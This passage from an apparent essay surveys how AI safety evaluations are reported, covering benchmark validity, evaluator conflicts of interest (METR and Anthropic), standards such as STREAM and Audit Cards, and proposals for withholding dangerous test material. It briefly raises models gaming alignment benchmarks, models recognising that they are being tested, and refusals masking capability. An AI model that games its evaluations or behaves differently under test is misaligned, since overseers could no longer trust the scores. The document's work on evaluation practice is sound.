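Some software engineers doubt that this format works. Baltes and colleagues cite Verdecchia and colleagues, who complain that sections on threats too often read like "laundry-lists". They also cite Lago and colleagues, who found the same problem in a decade of award-winning conference papers. Robillard and colleagues would prefer authors to explain the trade-offs in their design. For example, the refusal study could say that single messages let the team collect 1,500 answers, and that long conversations would have been more realistic but far fewer. Authors could add such a sentence to the table.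 Either format has a harder problem, which is that authors can't report a threat they haven't noticed. Baltes and colleagues consider this the most difficult part of writing the section.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Authors who use an existing benchmark take on any problems with how it defines what it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or unclear, leaving only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. The review singles out alignment benchmarks as often targeting contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".

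Several other findings bear on safety tests:

- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- About 39% took at least some of their items from whatever data were easily available.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52).

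Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on their findings, each with a checklist. They ask authors to define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and score its components separately. For a refusal benchmark, this would mean reporting results on requests for copyrighted text separately from results on requests for weapons. Separate results would have shown where the judge prompts in Zhang's experiment disagreed.

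They also ask authors to control for unrelated abilities. A weak model may give a garbled answer to a harmful request because it can't follow the instructions, and a judge that looks only for usable help will record this as a refusal. Testing the model on harmless requests of similar difficulty would show how often this happens.

Another recommendation is to choose items that represent the whole range of the task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Authors who reuse an existing dataset should report its known weaknesses and, if they modified it, compare scores on the old and new versions.

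Authors can also test construct validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. *Convergent validity* means different tests of the same ability give related scores. *Discriminant validity* means the scores also distinguish that ability from others. If two refusal benchmarks rank ten models in unrelated orders, at least one probably isn't measuring refusal. If both just rank the models by general ability, they may not be measuring anything specific to safety.

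A benchmark can also lose validity after publication. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. An author who uses a well-known benchmark should therefore state how long it has been public and whether the model's developer reports scores on it.

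### Does candour get papers rejected?

An author who writes "Nothing" in the third row of the table gives a hostile reviewer an easy objection, and a competitor who omits the row may avoid that objection. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that publication and reviewing norms can push authors to play down weaknesses.

NeurIPS and ARR tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but that doesn't show that reviewers comply. NeurIPS could test whether they do. According to its handbook, it runs randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an ethics board. With the authors' consent, it could give some reviewers a version of a paper with a frank limitations section and others a version with a vague one, then compare the scores.

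Baltes and colleagues try to change the incentive instead. They advise reviewers to ask for any important limitation that is missing, but to treat an absent or formulaic limitations section as a more serious fault that may justify a major revision. Where reviewers follow this advice, the vague paragraph counts against a paper more than the table does.

### Conflicts for assigning reviewers, and conflicts for readers

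In machine learning, "conflict of interest" refers to two different disclosures. One helps a conference choose reviewers. NeurIPS has authors and reviewers list their employers on their profiles, including part-time consulting, and uses the last three years of that history to keep colleagues from reviewing each other. Authors and reviewers also declare family members, close friends, doctoral supervisors and students, and anyone they have written a research article with in the last three years.

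These declarations protect the review process but tell readers of the published paper very little. They don't cover shares in the company that makes the tested model, or grants from it. Readers need a statement of funding and competing interests. NeurIPS and ICML both collect this information, but reviewers seldom see it. NeurIPS, for example, tells authors to leave acknowledgements out of the anonymous submission. None of ARR's eighteen checklist questions is about funding. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

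Authors should disclose more than the funder's name. A report by the London think tank RUSI (2026) on outside access to AI models carries a disclaimer that Google supported the project and that the views are not necessarily Google's. This is clear and better than no disclosure, but it omits how much Google gave and whether Google saw a draft.

### What matters in safety work

Safety researchers often depend on the company whose product they are testing, even if it pays them nothing. Most of the recent argument about this concerns outside evaluators, organisations that test a company's models and publish their findings. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators with access similar to that of senior staff. Its conditions for their independence are that AI companies do not own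 or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on what they find.

**Employment and equity.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is harder to say when an employment tie should count. The AEF-1 standard includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. In one case, an evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was in talks about a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. METR accurately answered "No" to the question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR evidently told readers more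 than the question required.

Ties to competitors matter too. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

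**Payment and access.** Even if an evaluator's fee is fixed, its next contract might depend on its findings. Free access to a model creates a similar pressure. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, together with background evidence from earlier models. Even an unpaid evaluator would find its next evaluation very hard if the company stopped cooperating. Papers should therefore report who supplied the access, for how long, and what the evaluator had to accept without checking.

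Describing an evaluator as "independent" also doesn't show how much access it had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

**Review before publication.** A developer may have the right to read a draft, edit it, cut material or stop publication. METR has worked under several such arrangements, including for a review of OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models (METR, 2025), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

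| Work by METR | What the developer could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of gpt-oss testing, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | OpenAI had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft; the conclusions did not change |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR wrote the first draft and approved the final version |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; the conclusions did not change |
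| Assessment of AI research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A reader who knew only that METR carried out all four would miss these differences. The veto is the most troubling right, even though Anthropic didn't use it on this review, because readers can't count the reviews a company blocks. The right to announce redactions is a useful safeguard. In the November assessment, METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

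When the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the author's judgement, so they need to know much more about who the author is and what the author stands to gain than if they could check the evidence and correct a biased analysis themselves. The November assessment is an extreme case, since few people outside METR and Anthropic can check how METR weighed the redacted material. Cotra makes a related argument that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

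Many papers cover all this with "The authors declare no competing interests." Suppose the team behind the refusal study had tested an unreleased model, acme-5, under an agreement with Acme. A fuller statement might read:

> Acme gave us free access to acme-5 for six weeks but did not pay us. We hope to test its next model. One author worked at Acme until March 2025 and still owns Acme shares. That author helped write the requests but did not label any answers. Another author discussed a job with Acme during the study. Acme could ask us to remove trade secrets but could not block publication. It asked us to cut a description of its filters, which was part of our evidence that the filters caused most of the refusals. Outsiders cannot test this version of the model.

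### What disclosure can't fix

Even after disclosing the shares, the author who owns them may still be inclined to read an ambiguous answer as a refusal. Readers learn from the disclosure that there is a possible bias, but not its size or direction. A conflict therefore needs a mitigation, just as a threat to validity does. For example, according to Bak-Coleman, American heart associations let panel members with relevant industry ties discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. In the invented statement, the shareholder similarly takes no part in the labelling.

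Excluding everyone with a conflict would often leave nobody to do the work. A company's employees may be the only people who can study an unreleased model, and their results can still be valuable. Former employees may also know best where to look for problems. Anthropic says some of the information in its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and gives this as a reason for restricting access further.

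Evaluators who depend on a company for access can still publish criticism of it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and judged the report's evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These reviews don't show whether METR would have been harsher if it didn't need access.

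It is also unclear how far back a disclosure should trace funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links from investors in AI companies to charities, and from those charities to evaluators. METR (2025), itself an evaluator, reports that its staff contributed to the AEF-1 rules. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that these connections changed any finding, and says the concern is the structure and how the public perceives it, regardless of what individuals intend.

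METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a workable test. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. Recent jobs, shares, talks about a job and publication rights would often fail that test, and authors can report them in a few sentences. Authors will find it harder to trace a donor's other investments, but if they name their main funders, readers can look into those investments themselves.

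## What do standards for safety evaluations add?

Many important safety results are published in AI companies' model reports or outside evaluators' assessments and never go through a conference. Outside assessments are likely to become more common, because companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

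No conference checklist governs companies' model reports, and nobody can desk-reject one for leaving out the number of test questions. The company often chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, all on a commercial schedule. Several groups have written standards for this kind of reporting.

### How STREAM works

The most detailed standard is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors included staff from METR, Stanford, the research organisation GovAI, and SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. The three lead authors each expanded a co-author's earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result with outside experts. They called it version 1 and expected to update it, but no second version seems to have appeared.

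| Group | Criteria | What a model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would matter, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
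| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, its effect on the company's decisions, and what evidence would have changed it |

Each criterion has a minimum and a level for full credit. For safeguards, the minimum is to state which ones were active and whether the testers tried to get past them. Full credit also requires some measure of how hard they tried, such as hours spent, or a reason for not trying. On each criterion, a report gets one point for full credit, half a point for the minimum and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion that applies.

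The information also has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the company's report omits them, the report fails that criterion. This requirement makes reports longer, but readers don't have to search several papers to find out what a score means.

Different assessors may give the same report different grades under STREAM, the same objection that Logullo and colleagues raised about scoring medical papers. McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two model reports with a late draft of STREAM, then clarified the wording. Their account of this exercise doesn't include how often the five agreed. Some requirements are also hard to grade because they apply only in certain cases. For example, a report must disclose any major limitation in a test's relevance to the threat, but an outside reader often can't tell whether the company left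 one out.

### Thresholds, elicitation and human baselines

STREAM starts with the *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and which AI capabilities would help them. In one of its examples, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant because hands-on technique would be a major barrier for such a group.

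The report should then explain which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In another STREAM example, undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed. For full credit, the report must justify the threshold and state whether the company set it before running the test. A company that sets its threshold afterwards can choose one that its model passes.

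The same question exposes a weakness in even the long version of the invented refusal study. If Acme cites the 94% refusal rate when it releases its model, readers still don't know whether a rate of 85% would have delayed the release. If Acme never set a threshold, readers can't tell whether the test could have affected the decision.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, more attempts, tools or extra training. STREAM covers all of these, along with the temperature and limits on computing time. It also covers whether the company released the tested version and, if not, how the capabilities of the tested and released versions compare.

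Refusals can make a capable model look weak. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 30%, but it answered 75% of the questions it attempted correctly. In its report on an unreleased model, SecureBio therefore compares scores corrected for refusals. It notes that two of the comparison models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests. SecureBio also states which of two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) it tested and which reasoning setting it used.

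Testing a version without safeguards avoids most refusals but doesn't always give the highest score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. They recommend testing both versions.

Elicitation also complicates comparisons between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's answers the same way, but not necessarily to give every model the same prompt. If evaluators want to measure the most a model can do, they learn little from a prompt that suits it badly.

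For human baselines, STREAM asks how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and how much time and which tools they had. Full credit also requires explaining what motivated them to do well. Unmotivated experts with ten minutes and no internet access would set a low baseline, making the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with its predecessor can understate the risk, because each release may look like a small step while the absolute level of risk keeps rising.

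### What did the company conclude, and could it have concluded otherwise?

STREAM's last group of criteria has almost no counterpart in the conference checklists. The report should state what the company concluded about the model's risk, how much each test contributed, and what the company did as a result. It should also include:

- the results that would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the company registered them in advance;
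- a forecast of how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it, or within 12 to 24 months as well if the company releases the weights;
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what they meant.

The third item matters because a careful test is of little use if the results arrive too late to affect the launch. The last item would show readers whether the company's own experts found the evidence convincing, though this depends on whether the company is willing to publish dissent.

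STREAM doesn't fully cover *uplift studies*, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. These studies can be more realistic than a benchmark but are harder to describe in a standard form. For safety, participants may work with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, which may be easier or harder to make than the pathogen itself. A study lasting a few days may also miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies and offer only preliminary advice, such as that researchers should explain how they chose the task and whether domain experts helped design it.

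### Three model reports, graded

In October 2025, three of STREAM's authors applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, counts 23 criteria after merging alternatives such as human and automated grading. Eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, eight more were met only in part, and none of the reports met the remaining seven.

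Scores for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The Gemini report shows how much an omission can matter. It compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When the graders added published scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The graders disclose that this comparison is also flawed, because the human scores for one test came from a harder version than the one the model took.

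The other case is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier version might not distinguish the two models.

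No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The Claude report, for instance, described one private test as 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a difficult procedure. The graders suggest that companies publish one redacted question. They are more sympathetic to companies that didn't state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, since a company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may find it hard to write down a rule in advance. They propose that companies publish an indicative set of results, which they could later revise.

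All three reports predate STREAM, so the grades can't show whether companies have adopted it. The graders also chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time and applied a standard they had helped write. However, they sent each company their assessment of its report and considered its objections before finalizing the grades.

### Audit Cards: who did the testing, and on what terms?

STREAM includes little about the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting on them, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The checklist can stand alone or form part of a model report.

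Three principles apply throughout. Evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their work. The checklist then has six features:

- **Who** the auditors are, including their expertise and background.
- **What** they evaluated, including the system version, the threat and the conditions under which the result would go out of date.
- **How** they evaluated it and how readers should interpret the scores.
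- **Access and resources**, such as whether they could inspect the model's internals or switch off its safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity**, which covers how the developer chose the auditors, who paid them, and what their contract let them publish.
- **Review and communication**, including whether anyone independent checked the work and how readers can report errors.

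Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on each principle and feature, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Principle or feature | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
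| Integrity | 0.15 |

No report scored 2 for access or integrity. Only three addressed integrity, and they mostly described the terms for people who provided human baselines, not for the auditors. None stated when its results would go out of date, for example after further fine-tuning. Scores also varied widely within the same company, with four Google DeepMind documents having overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

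The scores measure only disclosure. A report that states that nobody reviewed it, and explains why, can score 2 for review. The sample also includes general technical papers on new models, such as DeepSeek's, whose authors probably didn't consider them audits. But the low scores for access and integrity aren't confined to those papers. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero for integrity. METR's more recent reviews disclose far more, specifying what the developer could edit, redact or veto.

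Existing rules did little to encourage such disclosure. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents. Eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity, and two required or recommended them about access and resources. An evaluator could have followed most of these documents without disclosing how long it had with the model.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a card takes time away from testing, which matters when an evaluator has only ten days of access. But most of the facts about access and integrity are in the contract before testing begins, and copying them out should take an hour or two at most.

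### Evaluation Cards: assembling what others have published

Another weakness of forms is that people don't fill them in. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by collecting information automatically. Their online tool combines a database of test results, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model extracts from published sources, and model catalogues. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

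The tool first works out what each score refers to. For example, it finds that a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is the accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The tool then shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Non-specialists see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

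Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and maximum answer length from 95.6%. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's results on the same benchmark, the developer's entries contained an average of 0% of the basic settings, and the outsider's contained 16.6%.

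These figures describe the database, which may lack details that the original publications contain. This limitation probably affects another headline result more, that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Many of those fields come from a source that had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark therefore had no description in that source, however thorough its original paper was.

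The results on independent checking are more informative. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 sets of scores from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which could produce a difference that large on a small benchmark, but readers should still be wary of a score that nobody else has tried to reproduce.

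Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. But these figures cover published benchmark results. Outsiders can't produce a second score on a private test like the 33 bioweapons questions unless the company gives them the questions.

### Advice from a government institute and a developer

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has written shorter advice for evaluators of every kind, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published as a document of the International Network (AAIMES). Under this advice, evaluators should at least state the test's purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They should give more detail for riskier systems, but may withhold details that could help attackers.

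Its main addition to the conference checklists is the *context of use*, such as whether a test represents an ordinary user who sends a request once or someone who rephrases it hundreds of times to get a harmful answer.

The advice also covers when the test items were written. The correct answer to a question about who is prime minister of Canada changes over time, so a model could lose points for giving an answer that is correct for a different date. The same could happen in a safety test that asks about current laws or drug guidelines.

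Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's *propensity* to cause or contribute to harm, and of how severe the harm would be. STREAM, by contrast, covers what a model is capable of. A model might be able to explain how to make a toxin but always refuse to, so a report should say whether it measured propensity or capability. Severity matters too, because a single refusal rate counts help with a petty insult the same as help with a weapon.

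Anthropic includes requests from people who mean no harm, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. Refusing isn't always the safest answer to such a question, and a study that counts only refusals would miss a confident answer with the wrong dose.

This advice comes from a developer, Anthropic, that uses the same kind of evidence to justify its own releases. Anthropic has first-hand experience of how these tests go wrong, but it also has an interest in what outsiders accept as a good test. It says that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that somebody built. It also uses the results to decide what its next round of safety training should focus on, so a report should include whether the test influenced the training.

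### Compared with a conference checklist

Like the NeurIPS checklist, the safety standards cover limitations, and STREAM and the Canadian advice also cover statistical uncertainty. The safety standards are much weaker than the checklist on releasing code and data. STREAM requires only one sample question, partly because the full test may be dangerous to publish.

No single standard covers everything a reader of a safety claim needs. A company could earn full marks on STREAM without saying how much access an outside evaluator had, and an evaluator could complete an audit card without saying whether its findings changed the release. Tests that a company ran but didn't report are the hardest to cover. STREAM gives full credit for conclusions only if the report describes other important evidence, but the company decides which evidence is important.

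| Item | NeurIPS checklist | STREAM | Audit Cards | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty in the scores | Yes | Yes | Left to guides for each method | Yes |
| Code and data | Yes | One sample question | Left to guides for each method | Described in detail where safe |
| Exact model version | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation effort | No | Yes | Tools, time and computing power | Prompts and settings |
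| Danger threshold and its rationale | No | Yes | How to interpret scores | No |
| Evaluators' access to the model | No | Only which safeguards were on | Yes | No |
| Conflicts of interest | In a separate statement | Affiliations of question writers and graders | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on the release decision | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests run but left out | Only the extra computing | Only if important to the conclusion | Only whether the developer shopped around for auditors | No |

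## What if full disclosure would be dangerous?

The rewritten refusal study released every request and answer, on the assumption that none of them was dangerous. In a real study, some of the 90 answers that the judge didn't class as refusals might explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing those answers would let readers check the judge's decisions, but it would also give them the instructions.

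Publishing test items can do harm even without the answers. Attackers can use a list of working jailbreaks until the developer fixes the model. Requests copied from real conversations may include names or medical details. Publishing even harmless questions risks contaminating future training data. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, though mainly for their own benefit.

STREAM avoids the problem by requiring only one sample question. Two proposals from 2026 also specify who should see the rest.

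### The proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue in their May 2026 position paper that authors should be allowed to withhold dangerous material only if they show it to independent reviewers or limit their claims.

Their rules apply to *frontier AI safety claims*, which are safety claims that concern a highly capable general-purpose model and are likely to influence regulation, standards or purchasing. A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or if the paper presents evidence of dangerous capabilities. Because authors could avoid the second criterion by not claiming to have found anything, a paper also counts if it reports testing for any of four abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking autonomously, self-replication, and strategic deception.

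The definition is unclear in places. A paper that reports a CBRN score but draws no conclusion about safety seems to be both outside the rules, because it is purely descriptive, and inside them, because it reports a CBRN test. The definition also depends on how much computing a model's training took, which outsiders who test a closed model usually can't find out. But a claim about a smaller model also counts if a paper uses it to justify a wide release, so the refusal study would be covered if it called acme-4 suitable for release.

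If full disclosure would be dangerous, researchers would submit a *claim inventory*. For each claim, they would list its scope, the artefacts needed to evaluate it, how openly they will share those artefacts, and any uncertainty caused by limited access or later changes to the model.

The inventory includes a *scope statement* with four parts:

- which version of the model the authors tested, such as a launch candidate or a version with weakened refusals;
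- whether they tested it offline or in live use;
- which surrounding parts were running, such as monitoring or referral to a human;
- what remains uncertain, such as the judge's error rate or whether the model recognised the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then define three tiers of disclosure. Public release is the default.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they can claim |
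|---|---|---|---|
| T1: public | Release adds no material misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Prompts, code, scoring rubrics, data or substitutes, and the model version | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| T2: controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for the redactions to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
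| T3: restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | A public explanation of why | Context only |

The last row has the most important rule. Authors who can't show their evidence to anyone may still mention the result, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. At present, a company that hides its evidence can make the same claim as one that publishes it, which this rule would prevent.

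Five new questions on the NeurIPS checklist would put this into practice:

- **S1.** Does the paper make a frontier AI safety claim? Authors who answer "No" skip the rest.
- **S2.** Which tier applies to each claim, and why?
- **S3.** Have the authors provided the prompts, judge details, scoring rubric and model version under that tier?
- **S4.** What is the scope of each claim?
- **S5.** Does every numerical safety claim have a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty?

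S3 alone would fill three of the four gaps in the conference checklists. The fourth gap is the number of attempts per request, which none of the five explicitly covers, though a careful author might include it under S4.

NeurIPS would start with only the questions, which need no new reviewers. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review the confidential evidence for at most five papers and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on each. A single reviewer could handle less dangerous material. In the third year, papers would carry labels such as "Confidentially Reviewed". Authors who claimed T2 without a good-faith reason would then face desk rejection.

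### The Frontier-7B example

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented paper. It reports that training a model called Frontier-7B to refuse dangerous requests keeps the model's help with CBRN weapons below a danger threshold. The paper makes three claims.

The main claim is that the trained model stays below the threshold on 2,400 internal prompts. This claim falls under T2, so the panel receives the prompts, the judge's instructions, the reasoning behind the threshold, the score for each prompt and access to the model. The public summary says only that the panel found the claim adequately supported within its scope, with three minor gaps.

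The second claim is that the refusal rate on a published set of harmful requests rose from 71% to 94%, and anyone can rerun the test. (The example says that training "reduces" the refusal rate, which must be a slip.) The third is that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents. Outsiders can't review that evidence, so it stays in the paper as context and can't support a release.

The panel's three caveats are that the judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, that the authors didn't test the model as an agent, and that they didn't check whether it recognised the test.

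The first caveat may be serious. Suppose the threshold is useful help on 5% of prompts, and the judge finds it on 3%. If every disagreement were a harmful answer the judge had missed, the true rate would be about 11%. Also, according to the paper's scope statement, nobody estimated the judge's error rate, but the panel had an estimate.

The panel's caveats leave out a bigger problem. According to the scope statement, the authors weakened the model's refusals before the main test, so a low score would suggest that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, not that the refusal training worked. The example is only an illustration, so this doesn't invalidate the proposal. But it shows why the scope statement should be public even when the prompts are secret, since a reader could catch this error without seeing the prompts.

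### A code for the whole field

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code for journals, funders and laboratories as well as conferences. The Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment, or ECAISA, has eight principles:

1. Release code, data and evaluation materials, with documented exceptions for dangerous information.
2. Report failures and null results, and disclose funding, conflicts and access asymmetries.
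3. Match the strength of each claim to the evidence.
4. Have somebody independent try to reproduce or break the result.
5. Keep artefacts in permanent, versioned archives.
6. Make adversarial testing routine and report what it found.
7. Keep a register of assumptions, known unknowns and remaining risks.
8. State what the result does and doesn't imply for decisions. (One table in the paper describes this principle differently, as keeping speculation separate from fact.)

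The obligations rise with the stakes, which Navaie labels T0 to T3 (unrelated to the NeurIPS tiers). For exploratory work, researchers need only label their conjectures, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk requires independent verification and a report on adversarial testing. Claims used to justify deployment must follow all eight principles, unless there is a documented exception for dangerous information.

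A separate ladder covers disclosure:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0 | Code, data where legal, the evaluation pipeline and overall results |
| L1 | The same, with dangerous prompts, weights or attack details removed |
| L2 | Sensitive material to vetted outsiders only |
| L3 | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now; the material itself when the risk falls |

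Navaie compares this to the pharmaceutical industry. Drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data, but not how they make the drug.

Each decision to withhold something goes to a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and at least one outside expert. A company can substitute its own safety team for the expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but safety claims still need a named outside reviewer. Claims about deployment need a standing body that keeps minutes, like a hospital's ethics board.

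The committee must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, which level it chose, and when it will reconsider. It can't approve the restriction if any of these is missing. Its members then sign a public log entry. For the refusal study, an entry might read:

> Level L2 applies. We have withheld 12 requests about chemical weapons and all answers to them. Vetted researchers may apply for access. The next review is on 1 March 2027.

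Others can appeal against the restriction, the choice of committee members or a missed review date. The appeal goes to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision.

### Where the proposals differ

| | Vishwarupe and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to withhold | Authors propose a tier; reviewers and the panel can challenge it | A committee that includes the lead researcher |
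| What the public sees | The tier, a summary, the reasons and the panel's statement | The level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the committee's names |
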